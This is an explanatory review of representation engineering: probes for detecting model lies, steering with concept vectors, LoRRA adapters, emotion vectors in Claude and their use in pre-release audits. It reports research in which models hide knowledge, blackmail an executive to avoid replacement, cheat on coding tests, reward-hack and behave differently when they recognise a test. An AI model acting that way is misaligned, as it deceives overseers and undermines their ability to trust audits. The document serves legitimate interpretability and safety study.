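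A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it clears) of 0.85 on prompted lies. On the fine-tuned models it fell to 0.52, almost chance. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a poorly placed threshold. The probe also did badly when models were prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

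Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a similar probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found a problem in the code that set the threshold, and the corrected share of lies caught was 73.2%. Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues' detectors worked better on more capable models, though only for prompted lies.

Lies about what a model knows are particularly hard to detect because a lie and an honest reply can be the same sentence. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that said they didn't know the answers to hazardous questions, including questions they could answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on representation engineering's instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.12. The same kind of probe worked much better at a deeper layer, but with the usual threshold it still flagged none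 of the lies.

The better ranking may have come from the replies' wording. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, because nearly all the lies were denials and many of the honest replies weren't. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer", vectors from honest and deceptive role-play did no better than random directions on Llama. They also computed a vector by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could. This vector separated the lies from the honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

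With thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, a detector that caught 47% would flag 47 of the 100 lies in 100,000 replies, along with 999 honest replies, so about one flag in 22 would be correct. Such a detector might still help an auditor decide which transcripts to read, but it couldn't establish that a particular reply was a lie.

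### Four kinds of test

These detection results are all correlations, and reading accuracy alone can't show what a vector does in the model. Zou and colleagues recognised this and proposed four kinds of test.

A *correlation* test checks whether scores along the vector predict the concept, preferably on new kinds of examples. A *manipulation* test strengthens or weakens the activity along the vector and checks whether the output changes as expected. For example, subtracting the honesty vector made a model say that the world's highest mountain is in the United States. This is causal evidence, though the change can also come from something else that the vector carries.

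In a *termination* test, the researcher removes the activity along the concept's direction and measures how much the model's performance drops on a task that needs the concept. A large drop suggests that the activity was necessary, as long as removing a random direction causes a smaller drop. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the same information may also lie along other directions, as gender information did in word embeddings.

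A *recovery* test removes the concept completely, puts back only the activity along the vector, and checks whether performance returns. If it does, that activity was sufficient. The removal has to cover more than the activity along the vector, because otherwise putting that activity back restores the original activation, and performance recovers for any vector, even a random one. For example, if the activation is (2, 1) and the vector points along (1, 0), projecting out the vector leaves (0, 1), and adding back (2, 0) gives (2, 1) again.

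Zou and colleagues mostly ran correlation and manipulation tests. For the concept of utility, they also ran termination tests, and the vector that read the concept most accurately had almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

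## How does representation engineering change what a model does?

Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by shifting its activations towards or away from a concept. Zou and colleagues proposed three tools for this, called controllers: a fixed reading vector, a contrast vector computed for each input, and small added weight matrices trained to produce the shift.

The simplest method is to add a multiple of the reading vector to the model's activations at several layers. This makes the same change for every input, which Zou and colleagues saw as a weakness.

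A RepE contrast vector depends on the input. To make a model more truthful, a researcher runs the user's question x once with the request "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", then subtracts the second activation from the first:

v(x) = h(x, truthful request) − h(x, untruthful request)

The model then answers the plain question with a multiple of v(x) added to its activations.

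Adding a contrast vector at one layer changes the input to every later layer, so vectors computed in advance for those layers may no longer fit. Zou and colleagues therefore change the earliest layer first, compute the vector for the next target layer with that change in place, and continue in this way through the later layers. In the 13B version of LLaMA-2-Chat, they changed every third layer from 10 to 37, adding a quarter of the contrast vector each time. This takes more than three times the usual computation, because each input needs a run under each of the two contrasting requests as well as the ordinary run.

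### LoRRA

Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves that extra computation into training. It adds small weight matrices, called adapters, and trains them until the model produces the shifted activations without any special request.

A weight matrix W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers. A low-rank adapter leaves W as it is and adds the product BA, where B has 4,000 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,000 columns. Training adjusts only the 64,000 numbers in A and B. Adding BA to W once after training lets the finished model run as fast as the original.

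Each training step works as follows.

1. Take an instruction and its response from a general dataset. Write three versions of the text: x with no added request, x⁺ with the truthful request and x⁻ with the untruthful one. The response is the same in all three.
2. Run the original model on x⁺ and x⁻ and compute the contrast vector at each target layer: v = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻).
3. Set the target activation: t = h(x) + αv + βr. Here h(x) also comes from the original model, r is an optional reading vector, and α and β set the strengths.
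4. Run the model *with* its adapters on x and call the resulting activation p.
5. Measure the distance from the target and add it up over the target layers: loss = Σ ‖m(p − t)‖. The mask m is 0 for tokens before the response and 1 for tokens in it, so only the response counts.
6. Adjust A and B to make the loss smaller.

For a single token, suppose the original activation is (2, 1), the truthful version gives (2.1, 1.3) and the untruthful version gives (1.9, 1.2). The contrast vector is the difference between the last two, (0.2, 0.1). With α = 5 and β = 0, the target is (2, 1) + 5 × (0.2, 0.1) = (3, 1.5). If the adapted model currently produces (2.4, 1.5), that activation is 0.6 away from the target.

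Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0 in their honesty experiments, so the reading vector played no part. With α at 5, the model's training target lies five times as far away as the difference between the two requests, so the model learns more than to behave as if someone had asked for a truthful answer. Training took only 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each.

LoRRA can also shift different activations differently, while a fixed vector shifts them all the same way. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that if a layer computes Wh + b from an activation h, adding a fixed vector v to the output is the same as replacing b with b + v. An adapter instead replaces W with W + BA, which adds BAh to the output, so the shift depends on h. For example, if BA halves the first number and sets the second to zero, it adds (1, 0) to the output for (2, 1) but (−1, 0) to the output for (−2, 1).

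### Three ways to apply a vector

Zou and colleagues used three operations to combine a vector with an activation. The table shows the result of applying each operation to two activations on opposite sides of zero, with v = (1, 0).

| Operation | Formula | (2, 1) becomes | (−2, 1) becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | h + v | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Sign-dependent addition | h + sign(h · v) v | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) |
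| Projecting out | h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Adding v shifts every input's activation in the same direction, and subtracting v shifts it in the opposite direction. If v represents harmfulness, adding it makes harmless requests look more harmful to the model too. Sign-dependent addition instead adds v when the model already represents a request as harmful and subtracts v when it represents the request as harmless, which strengthens the existing distinction. With this method, the chat model Vicuna-13B refused harmful requests more reliably and still followed most harmless ones.

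The sign-dependent version works only if zero lies between the two groups. If harmless requests score 2 and harmful ones score 5, both scores are positive, so the operation is the same as plain addition.

### Results on TruthfulQA

The main test of control was TruthfulQA with standard scoring, which is based on the probability of each answer's text. Zou and colleagues used general instructions unrelated to the test to compute the reading vectors and train LoRRA. They also tried a variant of activation addition that takes the difference between the two requests at their last tokens. The table shows the percentage of questions LLaMA-2-Chat answered correctly.

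| Method | 7B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

All four methods helped, but asking the model to be more truthful did not raise its standard score. The contrast vector improved the 13B model by 18.1 points.

That improvement is less impressive next to the 13B model's verbal ratings, which scored 50.3% without any change to the activations, better than LoRRA and only 3.7 points below the contrast vector. But the 7B model's ratings scored only 32.2%, so for that model both methods produced correct answers that asking for ratings did not.

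### Why did the contrast vector do so much better?

The contrast vector outperformed the reading vector by 13.8 points in the 7B model and 11.6 in the 13B model. One explanation is that the useful shift differs from question to question. Suppose a request for truth moves one activation by (2, 3) and another by (2, −3). The average is (2, 0), so a fixed vector equal to that average supplies the shared 2 but neither the 3 nor the −3.

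Another explanation is that the contrast vector contains information about the particular answer being evaluated. The model processes the actual question and candidate answer with each of two requests about truth, and the difference between the resulting activations may reflect whether the model represents that answer as true. A fixed vector computed from unrelated instructions can't include this information, however well it represents truth in general.

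LoRRA helps separate these explanations because it processes each question only once, without the truthful and untruthful requests, and still achieved about two-thirds of the contrast vector's gain in both models. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the extra runs, and adapters trained on general instructions can produce it on new questions. The remaining third may come from judging the answer again.

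The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one fixed direction. The reading vector comes from PCA on rescaled differences, while the contrast vector is a plain difference that the researcher recomputes after each layer's change. A better test would average contrast vectors over many inputs and add the average at the same layers with the same strength. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that one fixed direction captures everything a request for truth does to a model. They don't show that the contrast vector is a better "truth direction", because it points in a different direction for each input.

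Later researchers have looked for more efficient ways to produce input-dependent vectors. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to generate a steering vector from the model's activations and a written description of the desired behaviour. After training on thousands of descriptions, it outperformed existing steering methods, even on descriptions not included in its training. But it performed only about as well as putting the description in the prompt.

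### Power-seeking and immorality in games

MACHIAVELLI is a set of text-based games that scores a player on reward, power-seeking and immoral behaviour. Zou and colleagues trained LoRRA adapters using contrasting requests to play a "power-seeking and immoral" character or a "power-aversive and moral" one. They trained one version of each model towards the first character and another away from it, and averaged the scores over 30 games.

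| Model | LoRRA training | Reward | Power | Immorality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | Towards | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B | Away | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B | Towards | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B | Away | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Training away from the bad character lowered power and immorality by 4% to 7%, with almost no loss of reward. Training towards it made the 7B model clearly more immoral but barely changed the 13B model.

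These effects are small, and Zou and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary from run to run. The training requests also told the model to pretend it was in a game, so the test resembles the training more than it first appears. The experiment lacks an obvious comparison, which is to put the "power-aversive and moral" request in the game's prompt, so it can't show whether LoRRA works better than prompting. Because each request combined power with morality, the results also can't show whether the model learned two changes or one general change towards better behaviour.

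### Reciting famous quotations

Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word, which is a problem when the text is private or under copyright. To reduce this in LLaMA-2 13B, Zou and colleagues computed one vector by comparing famous quotations with imitations written by GPT-4, and another in the same way from the openings of famous books. Then they gave the model the beginnings of more than 100 other famous quotations.

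| Vector | Unchanged model | Shuffled vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From quotations | 89.3% | 85.4% | 81.6% | 47.6% |
| From book openings | 89.3% | 87.4% | 84.5% | 37.9% |

The percentages are the share of quotations that the model completed exactly. Shuffling a vector's numbers changes its direction but not its length, and this had little effect, so the fall from 89.3% to 47.6% didn't come from merely disturbing the model. Encouragingly, the vector computed from book openings worked even better on quotations than the one computed from quotations.

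It is less certain what the vectors represent. Both come from comparing famous human writing with GPT-4's writing, so subtracting either one could push the model towards GPT-4's style. The model might then paraphrase a quotation instead of reproducing it exactly. Comparing famous quotations with obscure ones by human writers would help rule this out.

Zou and colleagues also tested whether the model could still give the years of well-known historical events. Its accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%, which they took as evidence that the vector represents rote memory rather than knowledge of the world. But exact recall of a long quotation is much easier to disrupt than a short answer. If a change gives each token a 5% chance of being wrong, a 15-token quotation is entirely correct only about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), while an answer of one or two tokens is still right at least 90% of the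 time. The gap between the two tests is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the two kinds of memory separately.

### Was bias removed from the medical descriptions?

When Zou and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-Chat 13B to describe typical cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 97% of its descriptions mentioned a female patient and 60% a Black female patient. For GPT-4, the figures were 96% and 93%. Zou and colleagues cite medical research showing that these proportions don't match the real patient population.

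"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" computed a bias vector from pairs of statements about race, one repeating a stereotype and the other contradicting it. Subtracting the vector cut the share of the model's patient descriptions that mentioned women to 55%, and the share that mentioned Black women to 13%.

Among the female patients, the share who were Black fell from 62% (60/97) to 24% (13/55), so the fall in Black female patients wasn't just a result of describing fewer women. The vector also changed the balance between men and women, although it was built from statements about race. Zou and colleagues concluded that the model has a unified representation of bias.

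The best evidence for their view is that the shares of men and women settled at about 50% each as they subtracted more of the vector. If the vector simply meant "female", subtracting more of it should have kept pushing the model towards men. They also found that LLaMA-2-Chat often avoids questions about bias, but that adding "Answer as succinctly as possible" to the prompt could make it give a stereotyped answer. With the vector subtracted, the model stayed fair under such changes.

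However, an equal split may not be accurate. The experiment doesn't compare the new percentages with the true shares of patients, so 13% could be further from the truth than 60% was. The results also don't include how often the model described Black men or left out the patient's race. A decisive test would include a disease such as ovarian cancer, whose patients are nearly all women. If subtracting the vector made the model describe half of these patients as male, it would be removing medical knowledge along with stereotypes.

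The output changed in a way that a simple push towards men wouldn't explain, but the experiment doesn't show that the model lost the association between sarcoidosis and Black women. Gonen and Goldberg could still recover gender from word embeddings after debiasing, and nobody ran a comparable check on the activations here.

### Training on activations since 2023

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) put LoRRA's effect on honesty to a harder test. The benchmark uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else and counts a contradiction as a lie. In LLaMA-2 7B, LoRRA raised honesty by 6.6%, less than the 12.2% gain from a system prompt asking for honesty. In the 13B model, LoRRA raised it by 13.1% and the prompt by 8.8%. Both models still lied under either method.

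Steering a newer model during use has since produced larger gains on MASK. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three steering methods raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The improvement was largest for facts the model had learned or that were in the prompt.

A fixed vector can also serve as a training target. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, computed an honesty vector as a difference in means and trained LLaMA-2-Chat 13B to make its activations point in that direction. The loss combined the cosine between the activation and the vector with a smaller penalty for wrong answers, which kept the text coherent. On 41 open-ended prompts that tempted the model to lie, GPT-4 judged the trained model more honest than an ordinary steered one 22 times and less honest 11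 times. With so few prompts, the difference could be chance. Fine-tuning on correct answers without the vector produced no significant improvement over the original model.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used a different target. If a user says "I like answer A" before a question, the model should answer as if the user hadn't said it. The paper's method, activation consistency training, penalises the squared distance between the model's activations with the opinion and the original model's activations without it. This is close to LoRRA with α = 1, because adding the contrast vector h(without) − h(with) to the activations with the opinion, h(with), gives h(without) as the target.

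In a first test, copying the activations from the question alone into a run that included the user's opinion made Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, less likely to side with the user's wrong answer. The share of cases in which it avoided doing so rose from 49% to 86%. Copying the activations at just one layer gave 65%, which suggests that no single layer accounts for the whole effect.

Training on activations reduced sycophancy in several Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, about as well as training the model to repeat the answers it gives to plain questions. Training on text was better at making models resist attempts to get around their safety training. These results are good evidence that activation targets work outside small experiments, but not that they work better than text targets.

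Both kinds of consistency training teach a model to keep doing what it already does in the plain case. If that behaviour is bad, training may make it harder to change. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is named for this danger.

Zou and others also turned representation control into a safety method. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains a model so that its activations on harmful responses move away from their original values. Schwinn (2024) found in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the claims about the method's robustness may be too strong. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) instead looks for safety features that later training has hidden in the model and trains the activations to move closer to them.

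More recently, researchers have used vectors to help other kinds of training. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering to produce more varied responses during reinforcement learning and rewards the better ones, so that the change in behaviour lasts after the steering stops. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) steers models while they learn from worked examples. For each prompt, the vector is the average activation over the reference answer minus the average over the model's own answer. The researchers removed the vector after training, so any improvement had to be in the weights.

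This method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen models when it used a separate vector for each prompt. The comparisons covered mathematics, programming and general reasoning. On one set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 64.1%, whereas random vectors lowered it to 54.8%. Separate vectors did better than a single average vector in seven of the 12 comparisons and tied in one. However, the researchers combined the two kinds of vector with the activations in different ways, so the difference may not come from the vectors alone. The same settings gave an average gain of only 0.2 points on a Llama model, which the researchers attribute to the choice of layer.

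*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that when a steering edit is written directly into a model's weights, further fine-tuning can bring the old behaviour back without reversing the edit. Developers would therefore need to test the behaviour again after each round of training, not just check that the edit is still in the weights.

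## What have concept vectors been used for in recent models?

Most of the experiments so far used a vector to change a model's answers on a test. Since 2025, researchers have also used concept vectors to track a chatbot's character, investigate why a model misbehaves and audit models before release. Some of these uses need only a vector that correlates with the concept, while others need one that also affects the model's behaviour.

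### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors, which are concept vectors for traits of a chatbot's character, such as sycophancy. They produced the contrasting examples with opposed system prompts, much as in *Persona Matters*. They used the vectors to monitor drift in a model's character, screen training data and counter unwanted changes during fine-tuning.

A concept vector can be useful for monitoring if scores along it correlate with a behavior, even if the vector doesn't cause that behavior. For example, a developer can score a model's activations along the sycophancy vector before and after an update and look for a rise. The score must not also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a change in the prompt's format.

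Screening training data requires more of a concept vector. The vector still doesn't have to cause the behavior, but its score on a text has to predict what the model will learn from that text. Suppose a model's own answers to some questions average 1 along the sycophancy vector, and the answers in a new training set average 4. A developer might expect training on that set to make the model more sycophantic, and could remove the highest-scoring answers. But a story about a flattering courtier could also score high without teaching the model anything about how to treat users.

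Countering a trait during fine-tuning requires a vector that causally affects the trait, because the developer changes activations along that vector to influence what the model learns. If the vector only correlates with sycophancy, for example, the model could still become sycophantic through other directions, much as word embeddings kept most of their gender information after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction.

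### Recursive feature machines

A difference in means can find a concept only if the two groups have different averages. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used the recursive feature machine (RFM), which doesn't have this limit. It trains a non-linear classifier on labelled activations and finds the directions that most affect the classifier's predictions. As few as 64 labelled prompts per concept can be enough.

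The researchers wanted vectors for concepts chosen in advance. The main alternative, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network trained without labels to split activations into many features. Someone then has to work out which feature, if any, matches the concept of interest.

An RFM repeats two steps at each layer:

1. Train a classifier f that predicts an activation's label from its similarity to the labelled activations. Similarity falls as the distance √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) between activations x and z grows. At first M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally.
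2. Compute the gradient of f at each of the n training activations, and replace M with the average of the gradients' outer products: M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ. Directions that affected the predictions now count more towards the distance.

After several rounds, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction to which the classifier's output is most sensitive overall.

Suppose a property is present when the first number in an activation is far from zero, whether positive or negative. The positive examples are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the negative ones are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero. If the classifier learns f(x) = x₁², where x₁ is the first number, its gradients at the positive examples are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which also average to zero. Each gradient's outer product with itself has a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere,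 so the outer products don't cancel. The top eigenvector of their average is (1, 0), the direction that determines whether the property is present.

It is not much use for steering, though. Adding (1, 0) to the activation (1, 0) gives (2, 0), which has more of the property, but adding it to (−1, 0) gives (0, 0), which has none. As with PCA, the direction's sign also has to come from labels. A follow-up, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), chooses the sign from the correlation between scores and labels, which is zero in this example. So the extra flexibility helps detect concepts that no single direction can steer, but steering still requires the concept to be roughly linear.

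Beaglehole and colleagues detect a concept by scoring the activation at every layer and training a final classifier on all the scores. The table shows how accurately several detectors recognise hallucinations (made-up information) from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column gives results for directions learned from question answering and tested on more general text.

| Detector | HaluEval questions | HaluEval general | FAVA |
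| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RFM, all layers | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% |
| RFM, best layer | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% |
| LAT | 77.3% | 80.1% | 54.5% |

RFM is far more accurate than LAT, the method of Zou and colleagues, on HaluEval's questions. But linear regression is nearly as accurate as RFM when it also uses all the layers, and the 2.3-point gap on FAVA is smaller than the margin of error. Most of the gain over LAT therefore seems to come from labels and combining layers, and little from non-linearity. All the trained detectors in the table beat GPT-4o on HaluEval's questions, where it scored 65.2%, though GPT-4o is an older model and had to judge the answers from a prompt.

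A vector only has to correlate with a concept to reach these accuracies. To steer models, Beaglehole and colleagues added a multiple of each layer's vector to the activations at every token. They steered towards other human languages, programming languages and Shakespearean English, and towards several concepts at once by adding their vectors. Earlier contrastive methods failed on some of these concepts.

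The study, published in *Science* in February 2026 according to MIT News, covers 512 concepts. It finds that vectors can transfer from one human language to another, which makes it less likely that they depend on particular words. According to UC San Diego, the researchers found newer and larger models easier to steer, but they couldn't test commercial models such as Claude because their activations are not public.

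### Emotion vectors in Claude

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for emotion vectors in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, spread over 100 topics. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for "desperate" is the average over the desperate stories minus the average over the stories for all emotions.

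This contrast removes whatever all emotional stories share, but things unrelated to emotion still affected some scores. So the researchers ran PCA on activations from emotionally neutral text and projected the top components out of every vector. They think the vectors probably still contain some accidental features of the stories. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a separate study, tries to prevent the problem from the start by using only input texts without emotion words.

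The emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. When a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raises the score for "terrified" in the later layers, although only one digit is different.

To test whether the vectors also affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to rank higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to rank lower (r = −0.74). Adding the blissful vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a rise of 212 takes an activity from winning half its comparisons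 to winning about 77%. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's activation and the activities' ranking was a good predictor of how adding that vector changed their scores (r = 0.85).

They then tested two kinds of misbehaviour. In the blackmail test, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the coding test, the model can't meet all the requirements honestly, but it can cheat by writing code that only works for the test cases. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or cheated in one scenario of each kind. The steering strength was 5% of the typical length of an activation.

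| Behaviour and vector | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail, "desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail, "calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating, "desperate" | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating, "calm" | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks and at twice the strength, cheating rose from about 5% with the desperate vector subtracted to about 70% with it added. The calm and desperate vectors had opposite effects, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the results. Negative emotion in general doesn't explain them either, since adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail rarer. Adding a little of the anger vector increased blackmail, but with a lot of it the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so could no longer use it as a threat.

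The claim that emotion concepts influence misbehaviour is causal, so steering is the right test for it. It is less clear that the vector adds *desperation*. The tokens it makes more likely include "urgent" and "bankrupt", so it might give later layers the information that time is short or that there are no other options. In one steered run, the model's reasoning focused on being destroyed within minutes. A person who believed that might also resort to blackmail, whatever they felt. Different vectors can also have the same effect on behaviour, so successful steering doesn't prove that the unsteered model relies on this one.

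The blackmail figures also come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5. The final version did not blackmail anyone, because it often identified the scenario as a test.

Another difficulty with using the vectors as a monitor is that the emotion they track may not be the Assistant's. In one blackmail transcript, the score for "desperate" jumped when the model read the executive's plea to keep the affair private. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point and don't keep a lasting record of how the Assistant character feels. They tried to train a probe for a lasting emotion, and it did well on new examples from the same dialogues. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training data.

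A high "desperate" score is therefore a reason to read a transcript, but it doesn't measure Claude's mood. It could still reveal something that reading alone would miss. In one run steered towards desperation, the model cheated on the coding task while its written reasoning stayed composed. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

### Audits before release

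Anthropic used emotion vectors in its tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published the results in April 2026 in a system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, the vectors came from contrasting the model's activations on stories about characters with different emotions, the same kind of contrast as in Sonnet 4.5.

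The audit investigated what leads the model to take destructive actions. Adding vectors for positive emotions made such actions more common, and adding vectors for negative emotions made them rarer. This is surprising because adding the happy vector to Sonnet 4.5 reduced blackmail. Perhaps positive emotion removes hesitation. In Sonnet 4.5, subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning then showed few moral reservations. The two audits don't contradict each other, since they involve different models and different behaviour, but developers can't assume that a more cheerful model is safer.

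The other main use was in an assessment of the model's welfare. According to *Section 5* of the notes, Anthropic read the emotion vectors while asking the model about its circumstances, while testing its preferences between tasks, and during deployment. The model's stated preferences correlated with its internal emotion scores. Anthropic also used emotion and persona vectors, along with features from sparse autoencoders, to examine episodes such as reward hacking that seemed to follow distress. Correlation is enough to show that stated preferences match internal states, but showing that distress caused the reward hacking also requires an intervention.

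Auditors face the same distinction when they ask whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In another system card, Anthropic reports suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and then repeating its behavioural audits, including tests of deception and sycophancy. This design suits a causal question because, if the model behaves worse after the suppression, its good behaviour in the original audit may have depended on recognising the test. Suppression can also damage the model in other ways, so it helps that Anthropic also tested its biology knowledge.

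For the later model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts, and a judge then scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The scores needn't come from concept vectors, but the same objection applies to vectors. A judge can find a plausible connection in a transcript, but measuring the effect requires comparing behaviour with and without the awareness, and the 43% figure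 is good reason to do so.

### Can a model report an injected concept?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can report on its own activations. Asking the model isn't enough, because models learn from human writing how people talk about their thoughts and can produce such talk without any access to their own activations. Lindsey therefore added the vector for a known concept to the model's activations and checked whether the model's report matched that concept.

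Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words by giving the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, recording the activation just before the reply, and subtracting the average over other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its network, and asked it to say whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model stayed coherent, named the concept correctly, and said that it detected a thought *before* it mentioned the word.

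Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. With nothing injected, none of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Choosing the best layer and strength somewhat inflates the 20% figure, but the gap between it and the false-alarm rate is too large for guessing to explain.

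A model's report is introspective only if it depends on the state it describes, and injecting a concept vector can test this by changing that state directly. It is harder to deal with the fact that the vector also makes the model more likely to say the concept's word. With "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". A model might in principle claim to detect a thought about oceans only because the vector makes it more likely to talk about them.

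Lindsey ran several checks on explanations like this:

- If the vectors simply made the model say yes, they should have the same effect on unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. They didn't.
- In a changed prompt, a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept it liked, so it no longer had to claim detection in order to mention the word. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.
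- Random vectors had to be much larger before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

The check with random vectors suggests that the model is more sensitive to meaningful directions than to arbitrary ones. However, reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength, and the words the model offered for them followed no pattern. So some of the detection may be a response to an unusual activation, while the vector separately makes the model more likely to name the concept.

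The ability also depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies pointed to the injected concept. Models trained only to predict text, and not later as assistants, often gave false alarms and did no better with an injection than without one.

Another experiment tests introspection without asking the model to look for injected thoughts. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended when Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations from before the reply. This result is harder to explain by the vector making the model more likely to mention bread, because the word is already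 in the text either way.

Lindsey also used the word vectors just to read models' activations, not to change them. Models were told to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and their activations moved towards the aquarium vector. When they were told *not* to think about aquariums, the effect was smaller but still above the normal level. All the models showed this pattern, including those that rarely detected an injected thought. The vector only has to correlate with the concept to produce this result, which doesn't show whether the extra activity affected what the models went on to write.

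## What can be proved about the difference in means?

The evidence for the difference in means has so far come from experiments on particular models, but two theorems explain part of its success. The first, about erasure, is that hiding a two-valued concept from linear classifiers requires making the two groups' average activations equal, and that doing so is enough. The second, about steering, is that a step along the difference in means never moves a linear predictor of the concept the wrong way. Both theorems hold for any network, but they cover only information that can be extracted with a weighted sum of the activations.

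### Equal averages defeat linear classifiers

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves the erasure theorem. Each activation x has a label, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A linear predictor gives x the score β · x + α, where β is a list of weights and α is a constant, and a loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The best constant score is the one that gives the lowest loss when every example gets the same score, regardless of x. Under the theorem, no linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant score if and only if the two groups have the same average activation.

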